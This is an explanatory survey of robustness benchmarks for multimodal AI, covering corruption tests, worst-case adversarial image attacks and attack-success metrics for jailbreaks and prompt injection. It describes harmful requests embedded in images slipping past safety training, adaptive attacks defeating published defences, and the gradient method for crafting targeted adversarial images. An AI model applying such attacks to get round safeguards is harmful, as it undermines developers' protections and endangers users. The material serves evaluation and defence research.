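# Robustness benchmarks for multimodal AI: what they measure, how they steer defences, and where they mislead

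## What a multimodal robustness benchmark is and what it is for

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, such as text together with images, sound or video. A robustness benchmark for such a model is a fixed procedure for testing whether it still behaves properly when its input is bad. The input may be a blurry photograph, an image whose pixels an attacker has changed to cause a mistake, or a picture of a page containing a written request that the model should refuse. Researchers and developers use benchmark scores to rank models, often on public leaderboards, and to argue that a defence works. A defence is any change to a model or the system around it that is meant to keep the model's behaviour correct or safe under bad input, such as extra training or an input filter.

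Most of the research concerns visual input. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. The model tested is therefore usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text and typically answers in text.

### How a vision-language model works

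Most current vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model (*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models*, 2025). The encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents its content. The connector, often a very small neural network, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the image and the written instruction as one sequence, which *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes as $(v_1,\dots,v_{N_V},t_1,\dots,t_{N_T})$, where each $v$ stands for a piece of the image and each $t$ for a piece of the instruction. It produces its answer from this sequence much as a text-only model would.

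The template is a few years old. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which connected a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model through a single table of trained numbers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, in which a two-layer network combines each two-by-two block of image features into one unit and the language model also receives features from several depths of the encoder. In both models, the encoder and connector process the image before the language model does, so their errors are passed on to it.

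Adding the image channel creates several new ways to fail. Developers usually reuse an encoder from earlier work on images alone, and Jain and colleagues point out that it keeps its old weaknesses. An image built to fool an ordinary image classifier can also fool the encoder, and the error then carries into the combined representation. Pixels are also easier to attack than words because their values can change by tiny amounts in either direction, which lets an attacker with access to the model's internals calculate how to adjust each one. Text is discrete, and in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still judged attacks that rely on such calculations unreliable against language models.

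A vision-language model inherits most of its safety training from its language model, which learned to refuse dangerous requests in written form. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) collects evidence that this training does not automatically carry over to images. The clearest case is a harmful request written inside an image. The encoder can read it, but the model may not refuse it as it would the same words entered as text. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Models whose image representations were further from their text representations gave more unsafe answers, and narrowing that distance during training preserved more of the language model's safety behaviour.

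Finally, a model can fail because of how the image and text combine. A harmless picture and a harmless sentence may together make a harmful request, or the two may contradict each other and leave the model to favour one. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that several models favour the text and treat the image as secondary. Testing the encoder or the language model alone would miss such failures.

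### The parts of a benchmark

Every robustness benchmark has five components: test items, a change or attack, a system under test, a scoring rule and a summary number. A recent example is *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which measures how well vision-language models perform on damaged and altered images.

Saxena and colleagues test models on multiple-choice questions about images: 869 from MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which asks professional-level questions with ten options each. It isn't obvious from reading a question whether it tests what it should, so they also ran every model without the images and called the difference in accuracy the visual gain. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, the gain was 48.2 percentage points on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro it was 7.1 points, with the model scoring 31.5% with the images and about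 24% without them, where blind guessing would give 10%. Damaging an image can't lower accuracy much if the image contributed so little to it. Safety items can have a related flaw, visual leakage, in which the text alone reveals the danger that the image was meant to convey, so a model can refuse correctly without understanding the image.

VLM-RobustBench alters the image in one of 49 ways and leaves the question unchanged. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 of the alterations at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, either on or off, which makes 133 settings. A security test replaces the alteration with an attack, so it also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a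 threat model, a defence's claim is either impossible to falsify properly or trivial to falsify, since an attacker with no limits can replace the image altogether.

The system under test includes more than the model's weights. The standing instructions given to a model, the randomness of its output and any filters around it can all alter the result, so *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes these settings in its formal definition of the target system. Saxena and colleagues ran 11 models but compared only nine directly, because the other two use extra computation to reason before they answer.

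A program scores multiple-choice questions by extracting the chosen option and checking it against the answer key. Free-form answers to dangerous requests need a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the score.

A benchmark's summary number depends on a good deal of judgement that is easy to miss. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, combines 40 tasks, 22 kinds of disturbance, three severities and five runs of each into 13,200 trials. Every kind of disturbance has equal weight. Since ten of the 22 affect vision and two affect the robot's environment, vision makes up 45% of the total and the environment 9%. These shares depend on how many disturbances the designers thought of in each group, and don't measure how often a robot will meet them.

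An average can also hide the result that matters most. In VLM-RobustBench, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answers 90.7% of the MMBench questions correctly on clean images. Saxena and colleagues report its losses relative to visual gain. Converted back to percentage points, the average loss over all 133 settings is about 1.7 points, but the worst setting lowers accuracy by 29.4 points. A developer whose software resizes images badly before passing them to the model would want to know about the larger loss.

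### Three different questions about robustness

"Robust" can mean that a model does well on average when its inputs have ordinary damage, that it still works under the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, or that it behaves safely when someone tries to make it misbehave. A model can do well on any one of these and poorly on the others.

For ordinary damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the standard formula. They wrote it for image classifiers; with a written question $q$ added, it becomes

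$$R_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,q,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x),q)=y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ the right answer, $f$ the model and $D$ the population of test items. $C$ is a distribution over kinds of damage, and $c$ is one draw from it, such as fog or a certain amount of blur. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an expectation, an average weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs. The weights should approximate real frequencies, but most designers give each item on their list the same weight. A security camera and an office scanner would also need very different lists.

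The worst-case question replaces the average over changes with a minimum:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta,q)=y\}\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An image therefore counts as a success only if the answer stays right under every permitted change. Usually, $S$ contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a fixed budget, $\varepsilon$. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) used budgets of 16, 64 and 128 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The largest lets every pixel value move by half its range, which is enough to be visible.

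Hendrycks and Dietterich, in passing, wrote the minimum outside the probability, which taken literally means that a single change is applied to all images. Carlini and colleagues put the equivalent operation inside, so the attacker can choose a different change for each image. This is the harder test, and it is what worst-case robustness usually means.

Measuring an average is easier, since a few hundred or a few thousand random draws give a decent estimate. But random draws are nearly useless for finding a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. An attacker can search for the failure instead of drawing at random. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a middle ground, robustness to most permitted changes rather than all, because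 training against the worst case can reduce ordinary accuracy too much. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) recommends reporting average and worst-case results side by side, even where nobody expects an attacker. That seems right, because the gap between the two results is itself informative.

Malicious requests and planted instructions need a different kind of formula, because there is often no single right answer to compare with. Two situations fall under this heading. In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent, and a third party has planted an instruction in material that the model reads while working for that user, such as a web page or a screenshot. What counts in both cases is whether the attacker got the behaviour they wanted. Adapting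 the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the quantity of interest is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{g\sim G}\big[s(L(\tau(g)),g)=1\big],$$

where $g$ is an attacker's goal drawn from a population $G$ of goals, $\tau$ turns that goal into an actual input of text and images, $L$ is the system, and $s$ is a perfect criterion of success. For a prompt injection, the input also contains the user's own harmless task. Nobody has access to $s$, so a benchmark uses its judge $J$ and a finite list of $n$ goals, and reports the attack success rate (ASR):

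$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(L(\tau(g_i)),g_i\big).$$

With one attempt per goal, the ASR is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. Many published rates allow several attempts per goal and record a success if any of them works, so an ASR is not really interpretable without the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much difference this number makes. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 1% chance per attempt and 392 attempts, the result is 98%. They also tested Llama 2, a model from 2023, for which an earlier study had reported a 31% success rate on 160 plain requests, each made once and with no jailbreak. When they made each request 50 times and increased the randomness of the output, the rate rose to 83%. The two studies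 used somewhat different judges, but that can hardly account for the whole gap.

In tests of misread images, ASR has another definition again. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by $M$, the number of items that the classifier answered correctly before the attack:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{class}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{\text{adv}})\neq y_i\}.$$

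If a model starts at 80% accuracy and an attack has a success rate of 50% in this sense, the model still answers 40% of all items correctly. Subtracting the success rate from 100% wrongly gives 50%.

A model can also get a low ASR on harmful requests simply by refusing everything. A safety test therefore needs harmless requests as well, to measure over-refusal, which is refusing requests the model should have answered.

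### Why a finite list of attacks flatters the model

The minimum in the worst-case formula runs over every permitted change. For a colour image of ordinary size there are far too many to check, so evaluators run a handful of attacks and report robust accuracy, the share of test items that the model still answers correctly after every attack tried. Call the changes they tried $A$. Since $A$ is only a part of $S$, the minimum over $A$ can equal the minimum over $S$ or lie above it, but never below:

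$$\min_{\delta\in A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta,q)=y\}\ \geq\ \min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta,q)=y\}.$$

This holds for each image, and so for the average over images. If the attacks stay within the rules and the scoring is correct, measured robust accuracy on a given set of test items can overstate the true value but not understate it. Running another attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

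Evaluators can make the overstatement worse by reporting attacks separately. Suppose a model answers 100 images correctly before any attack. One attack breaks 30 of them and another breaks 35, including 20 that both break. Together they break 30 + 35 − 20 = 45 images, leaving 55 that the model answers correctly under both attacks. Reported separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 70% and 65%, with an average of 67.5%. Even the lower score is ten points too high. A reader who has only the separate scores can't work out the combined one, which could be anywhere from 35% to 65% depending on the overlap.

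Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme example of this. Suppose there are a thousand test items and a thousand attacks, and each attack breaks a different item. Each attack on its own has an error rate of only 0.1%, so the model would look very robust in a table of results. Yet an attacker who picks the right attack for each item could cause an error on every one. Goodfellow's remedy is to take the worst result for each item before averaging. This assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and see which one works, and Goodfellow concedes that a real attacker may lack the time or may lose their account for trying.

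The same caution applies to "worst-case" figures in tests of ordinary damage. The large Qwen3-VL model loses 29.4 points in the worst of 133 settings, each applied to every question, which leaves its accuracy at 61.3%. The share of questions it answers correctly in all 133 settings can't be higher than that and may be much lower.

One successful attack within the rules shows that the model can fail on that item. Even many failed attacks show only that those attacks failed, so their value as evidence depends on how hard and how cleverly the evaluators tried. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

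### Five uses, and what each demands

Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation's purpose should determine its method. Testing a spam filter against outsiders who can't inspect it requires a very different method from estimating the worst-case performance of a self-driving car's vision system. Multimodal benchmarks serve at least five purposes, and a test that suits one may be quite wrong for another.

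Comparing models is the most familiar use of a benchmark. It requires the same items, the same changes, the same judge and the same way of aggregating scores for every system. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a flawed published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a reported success rate of 89% and another had 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. A comparison also needs enough items, and scores far enough below the maximum to leave room for differences. On clean MMBench images, the nine models that Saxena and colleagues compare directly all score between 85.3% and 90.7%. With 869 questions, the standard error of each score is about one point, so the order of models with similar scores means little. A benchmark is saturated, and no longer useful for ranking, once most systems score too close to the limit to be told apart.

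A test of a defence must compare the model before and after the defence is added, under a stated threat model. A static test, which uses attacks fixed before the defence existed or without regard to it, is a reasonable first check. Carlini and colleagues consider it necessary but far from sufficient, because a real opponent will study the defence and design or tune an attack against it, known as an adaptive attack. The test must also record how much the defence reduces ordinary accuracy and increases over-refusal.

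Someone looking for a weakness can do without most of this. They need broad coverage and a detailed breakdown of the results, and the summary score is nearly useless to them. Saxena and colleagues found that turning a picture upside down lowers MMBench accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations do at full strength. Inverting the colours lowers accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. An engineer can act on results like these. Strict comparability is unnecessary, and a single odd example found by hand may be more useful than another thousand routine items.

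A benchmark used to catch regressions, meaning things that a new version of a model does worse than the old one, must above all be repeatable. The items and settings must stay identical. Random elements should too, so it helps that Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seed for each image. The test should take little enough compute to run often, and it should record every answer, because totals can hide regressions. Two versions may both score 90% even though the new one has lost 30 questions that the old one got right and gained 30 others. If the lost questions are all about road signs in fog, the new version has probably become worse at that task, and the total doesn't show it.

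The most demanding use of a benchmark is to support a release decision or an outside audit. For these purposes, the system has to be good enough, not just better than a competitor. The evaluators have to test the product as users will get it, with its filters and tools, against the harms possible in its setting. Even low attack success rates matter at scale, since an attack that works 0.1% of the time will work about a thousand times in a million attempts. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so the decision-maker also needs to know how much skill, access and computing power went into the attacks. An auditor should also have test items that the developer has had no chance to practise on.

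These demands conflict, most clearly over whether to keep the test items fixed. Comparing rival models, or versions of one model, over time requires the same items. But models can learn fixed items, either because developers train on them deliberately or because the items end up in the training data by accident. A rising score may then reflect familiarity more than robustness. New items avoid this problem, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated the problem and asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in their benchmark, and to say so clearly if they did. Such a request works only to the extent that developers honour it and know what their training data contains.

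Thorough testing also makes defences harder to compare. An attack built for one defence gives the best evidence about that defence, but when each defence faces a different attack, the results don't form a ranking. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures aren't necessarily comparable across the 12 defences. Broader coverage, in turn, can make each result less precise. To keep testing manageable across 133 settings, Saxena and colleagues used a 20% sample of each question set, which is reasonable for finding weak spots but poorly suited to separating two models half a point apart.

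## Benchmarks of damaged, altered and distracting inputs

A corruption benchmark measures how much accuracy a model loses when its input has ordinary damage. Its designers start with questions that have known answers and record the model's clean accuracy, which is its score on undamaged inputs. They then write a program for each kind of damage, such as noise, blur, fog, compression or rotation, usually with several severity levels. The model answers the same questions at every setting, and the designers compare each score with the clean one. The method assumes that the damage leaves the right answer unchanged, and most designers also assume that a higher severity level is harder for the model, but both assumptions sometimes fail.

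### Absolute and relative drops

Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be a model's clean accuracy and $A_{c,s}$ its accuracy under damage of kind $c$ at severity $s$. The loss can be absolute, in percentage points, or relative to the clean score:

$$\Delta_{c,s}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{c,s},\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{\Delta_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank models differently. In VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 35.2% on the clean MMMU-Pro questions and loses 9.0 points in its worst setting, while InternVL3.5-14B scores 42.0% and loses 9.6 points in its own worst setting. Qwen has the smaller absolute drop, but it loses 25.6% of its clean accuracy, compared with 22.9% for InternVL. InternVL also still answers more questions correctly, 32.4% against 26.2%, which is probably what a user cares about. The absolute drops differ by only about three questions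 out of 532, too few to justify choosing one model over the other.

The same ambiguity appeared in ImageNet-C, the 2019 benchmark for image classifiers that later designers copied. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier:

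$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a newer classifier, had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. But its error rate on clean images was almost half lower, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error rates before comparing the models, they found that the newer ones were better at recognising objects in general but no better at withstanding damage.

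An mCE can still mislead in this way. Saxena and colleagues report an mCE of 62.9% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on MMBench, with Google's Gemma 3 as the baseline, and name Qwen the most robust model on that question set. But Qwen's clean error rate of 9.3% is already 63% of Gemma's 14.7%. Most of the benchmark's changes reduce accuracy only slightly, so the mCE here mostly reflects clean accuracy.

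### An early benchmark for vision-language models

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, studied how adapting a general model to a task with extra training affects its robustness. They compared 11 methods, including full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, and adapters, which train small added layers and leave the original weights unchanged. They built seven test sets by applying 96 visual corruptions to four existing datasets and 87 textual corruptions, such as typos and inserted words, to three of those datasets.

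The main measure was relative robustness, the score on damaged inputs divided by the score on clean ones. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, a model with a single adapter kept 85.8% of its accuracy under the strongest image corruptions and 77.6% under text corruptions. A fully fine-tuned model was slightly more accurate on clean inputs but kept 84.9% and 73.7%. Across the three question sets, text corruptions reduced accuracy more than image corruptions did, and errors in individual characters reduced it most. This may reflect the datasets as much as the models, because many questions could be answered from the text. Most of the adapted models still kept over half of their accuracy when a blank image replaced the photograph.

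Surprisingly, relative robustness tended to fall as Chen and colleagues increased the adaptation data from 20% to 100% of the training set, while clean scores rose steadily. Relative robustness falls whenever clean accuracy improves proportionally faster than accuracy on damaged inputs, so this result doesn't show that more data makes a model worse on damaged inputs. For example, if extra data raised clean accuracy from 50% to 60% and accuracy on damaged inputs from 45% to 51%, relative robustness would fall from 90% to 85% even though the model answered more of the damaged questions correctly.

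### VLM-RobustBench

VLM-RobustBench, from March 2026, tests newer models on a much wider range of damage. The 11 models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters and come from four families with public weights (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). The 133 settings cover 49 types of change, including the usual noise, blur and weather, as well as warping, blocked-out areas, changes of resolution, watermarks and overlaid text.

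The most harmful changes disturb the spatial structure of the picture. At full strength, upsampling, which enlarges an image by interpolating new pixels, lowered MMBench scores by 26 to 34 points and was the worst setting for every model. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points. Changes to geometry or resolution accounted for about two thirds of the drops of more than ten points on MMBench and all of those on MMMU-Pro. Heavy JPEG compression, which looks bad to a person, lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that the image encoder is responsible, because it processes an image as a grid of patches and warping disrupts the content of each patch.

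The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families.

| Change | Qwen3-VL, low / middle / high strength | InternVL3.5, low / middle / high strength |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
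| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Harm usually rises with severity, but glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, is an exception. On average, it was the most harmful change at low strength, and in both families it did less harm at each higher strength. Only the width of the blur changes between settings, so stronger smoothing may hide the displaced pixels that confuse the models. Severity labels are also unreliable for comparing different kinds of damage, since glass blur at its weakest does far more harm than JPEG compression at its strongest.

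Saxena and colleagues counted how often a model's score fell more at one strength than at the next strength up. This happened in 30.2% of the combinations of model and change on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect true model behaviour, because the damage is fixed and the models answer deterministically. But the results still depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Judging by how many answers changed at low strength, the standard error of a single drop is about 0.6 points on MMBench and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro. Most low-strength changes lower the score by a point or less, so many of the reversals could be chance. The result for glass blur is too large and too consistent to be explained by chance.

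Some of the alterations also change the right answer. Mirroring a picture lowered MMBench scores by 6.9 points, and inverting its colours lowered them even more. Saxena and colleagues scored responses to the altered images against the original answers, so a model that describes the altered picture accurately gets a question wrong if it asks which object is on the left or what colour a car is. They read the large drop for upside-down pictures as a sign that models expect a certain orientation. That is plausible, but without checking the questions it's hard to tell how much of the loss from flips and inversions comes from model errors.

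Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Saxena and colleagues counted the share of settings in which a model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy on MMBench. For InternVL3.5 this was 9.8%, 8.3% and 9.0% at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and for Qwen3-VL it was 3.8%, 5.3% and 3.8% at 4, 8 and 30 billion. The share varied more between the two model families than with size. Extra reasoning didn't protect Qwen3-VL-8B either. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, almost 15 points above the ordinary version, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared in each version's worst setting, where they scored 26.9% and 26.2%.

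### Reworded questions and distracting material

A model's answer can also change when the picture stays the same. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) tests this with multiple-choice questions in five categories, including counting, spatial order and knowledge of different cultures. It varies the instructions, the answer options, the required output format and the number of correct options. The tested models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaVA 1.6, are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

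To test the effect of the answer options, the benchmark paired each question with three different sets of four options and counted it as correct only if the model got all three right. In the counting questions, the correct number was the same in every set and only its phrasing changed. LLaVA 1.6 fell from 45.2% to 11.6% on these questions, the largest drop in that category. Its score was only slightly higher than the 9% or so expected from a model with an independent 45.2% chance of answering each version correctly. Gemini was more consistent, scoring 36.4% where the same calculation gives 19%. People answered 92% of the counting questions correctly in the basic version of the test.

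The output format could matter even more. Idefics2, a small open model, scored about 47% on counting when it had to answer with a letter and zero when it had to use JSON, a structured format that other software can read. On a separate set of questions that allowed any number of correct options, it scored 100% in JSON whenever no option was correct, presumably because the scoring program treated an unreadable answer as "none of them". Neither JSON score measures the model's ability to count, but the zero would matter to a developer whose software needs JSON.

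In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading material to school science questions. Their benchmark, I-ScienceQA, has 8,100 items in four forms. The distraction is either an image or a text hint, added on its own or alongside an image or hint already in the question. Liu and colleagues conclude that text generally distracts models more than images do.

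Their figures only partly support this. When the distraction stood alone, every model they could compare lost more accuracy to text. The two-billion-parameter InternVL2 model lost 9.05 points with an added hint and 4.60 with an added image. When the distraction was added to existing material, several models, including all four sizes of InternVL2, lost more to the image. Images also did more damage on a second benchmark, which they built from questions about real-world scenes. Qwen2-VL's accuracy there fell from 67.19% to 62.09% with extra text and to 56.99% with an unrelated image. Whether text or images distract more seems to depend on where the useful information is.

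Other results suggest that I-ScienceQA measures more than distraction. Three models scored over six points higher when an unrelated picture was added to the real one. When Liu and colleagues instructed models to ignore irrelevant material, the smallest Qwen2-VL model's accuracy on questions with an added image rose from 63.30% to 73.80%. But the added image hadn't lowered its accuracy, so the instruction must have helped in some other way. Several of the models had also been trained on the original science questions, which may have inflated their scores.

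### Training on the tested damage

Once designers publish a list of corruptions, developers can use the same programs to generate unlimited training examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions but allowed other distortions, including uniform noise, which looks a lot like some of the noise in their test.

Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training doesn't ensure that a benchmark measures robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained image classifiers on altered copies of small photographs, a technique known as data augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training images had. Colour alterations gave no benefit, but classifiers trained on geometric alterations did much better than one trained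 on clean images, because the geometric method overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur.

Mintun and colleagues then measured this resemblance. They described each alteration $t$ by the average change $f(t)$ that it causes in a neural network's internal representation of an image. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

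where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of the alterations that the training method produces, and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses only the closest alteration in the sample, because a few similar examples are enough. In one experiment they mixed two corruptions in the training data and reduced the share of one of them, impulse noise. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. They then compared 512 training methods on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, methods that came closer to the corruption tended to produce fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

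This suggests that part of the published progress on ImageNet-C came from training images that happened to resemble the test images. Mintun and colleagues checked this by building a set of corruptions deliberately unlike the old ones. Methods designed for corruption robustness did significantly worse on the new set, though some still beat ordinary training, so some of the progress was real. The concern still applies, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

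The evidence on vision-language models is thinner. Liu and colleagues split I-ScienceQA into training and test portions and fine-tuned two models on the training portion. On questions with an added image, LLaVA-7B improved from 51.50% to 64.64% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 81.37% to 86.50%. Because both portions use the same source of questions and the same methods of generating distractions, the models may have learned to ignore irrelevant material, or they may have become familiar with this kind of question and picture. Testing them on distractions from a different source would help show which explanation is right.

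Saxena and colleagues recommend that developers train on heavy resampling, elastic distortion, flips and blur, the changes that did the most harm in their own test. This is sensible for developers whose users send in warped scans, but a better score on VLM-RobustBench after such training is weak evidence that the model can handle damage it hasn't trained on. Training on mirrored pictures without correcting the answers could also teach a model to confuse left and right.

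### Deployment, regressions and opponents

Corruption tests are most useful when the damage resembles what a product will encounter. A company that reads photographed receipts can test blur, shadows and bad resizing at realistic strengths, and leave out snow. Its tests should also allow for any adaptation its engineers would make in practice. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an objection that tests like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications, because they give the model no prior knowledge of the damage even when it encounters the same kind repeatedly. For example, a fixed camera with a scratched lens produces the same flaw in every image, so its operator can adapt the model to it.

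The tests are also good at catching regressions if developers keep the individual answers. Saxena and colleagues split each accuracy drop into harmful flips, where damage turns a right answer wrong, and helpful flips, where it turns a wrong answer right. On MMMU-Pro with low-strength damage, 2.16% of answers flipped harmfully and 1.74% helpfully. The net loss was only 0.4 points, although almost 4% of the answers changed between right and wrong. A developer could compare two versions of a model in the same way.

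A corruption test can't show how a model behaves under attack. Its designers choose the damage without looking at the model's answers, whereas an attacker searches for the version that makes the model fail. A defence can help against ordinary damage but not against attacks, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing, which attackers had already bypassed, and found that it still made a classifier's predictions substantially more stable under everyday changes. Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-7B an image encoder trained to resist attacks. The model then scored 0.85 points higher on questions with an added image and slightly lower with the other three kinds of distraction.

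## Benchmarks of worst-case image changes

A worst-case benchmark measures how often a model still answers correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each image, usually within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on how far each pixel value can move. With $\varepsilon=4/255$, a colour value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judge changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible, while a user who looks closely might notice 4/255. The picture still shows the same thing, so the right answer stays the same, which isn't always true when corruption tests flip images or invert their colours.

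### How the search works

Evaluators search for a harmful change using the model's own internals. They start with a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. From the model's weights they calculate the gradient of this loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. They move each value a small step in the harmful direction, bring back any value that has passed the limit, and repeat. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

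$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},q,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $q$ the question, $y$ the right answer and $\eta$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and $P$ returns the image to the permitted range. Although the method's name includes the word "descent", each step is meant to increase the loss.

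For a vision-language model, the loss covers every word of the answer:

$$L(x,q,y)=-\sum_{t}\log \Pr(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,q).$$

An untargeted attack raises this loss to make the model answer wrongly. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with a sentence the attacker chooses and lowers the loss to make the model produce it. Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can inspect the model's weights.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

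A badly tuned search makes a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the search with no direction to follow. In one published model, almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the same search much more effective.

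Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. The first two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of them uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the final score follows Goodfellow's rule of taking the worst result for each item. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences.

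Later in 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. It ranks image classifiers at fixed budgets, such as 8/255 for the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 4/255 for ImageNet. To keep the scores reliable, they excluded three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradients are mostly zero, because a gradient search can't work on them.
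- Models with random components, because the gradients become noisy and the answer to the same image can change from one run to the next.
- Models that run an optimisation loop before answering, because calculating gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

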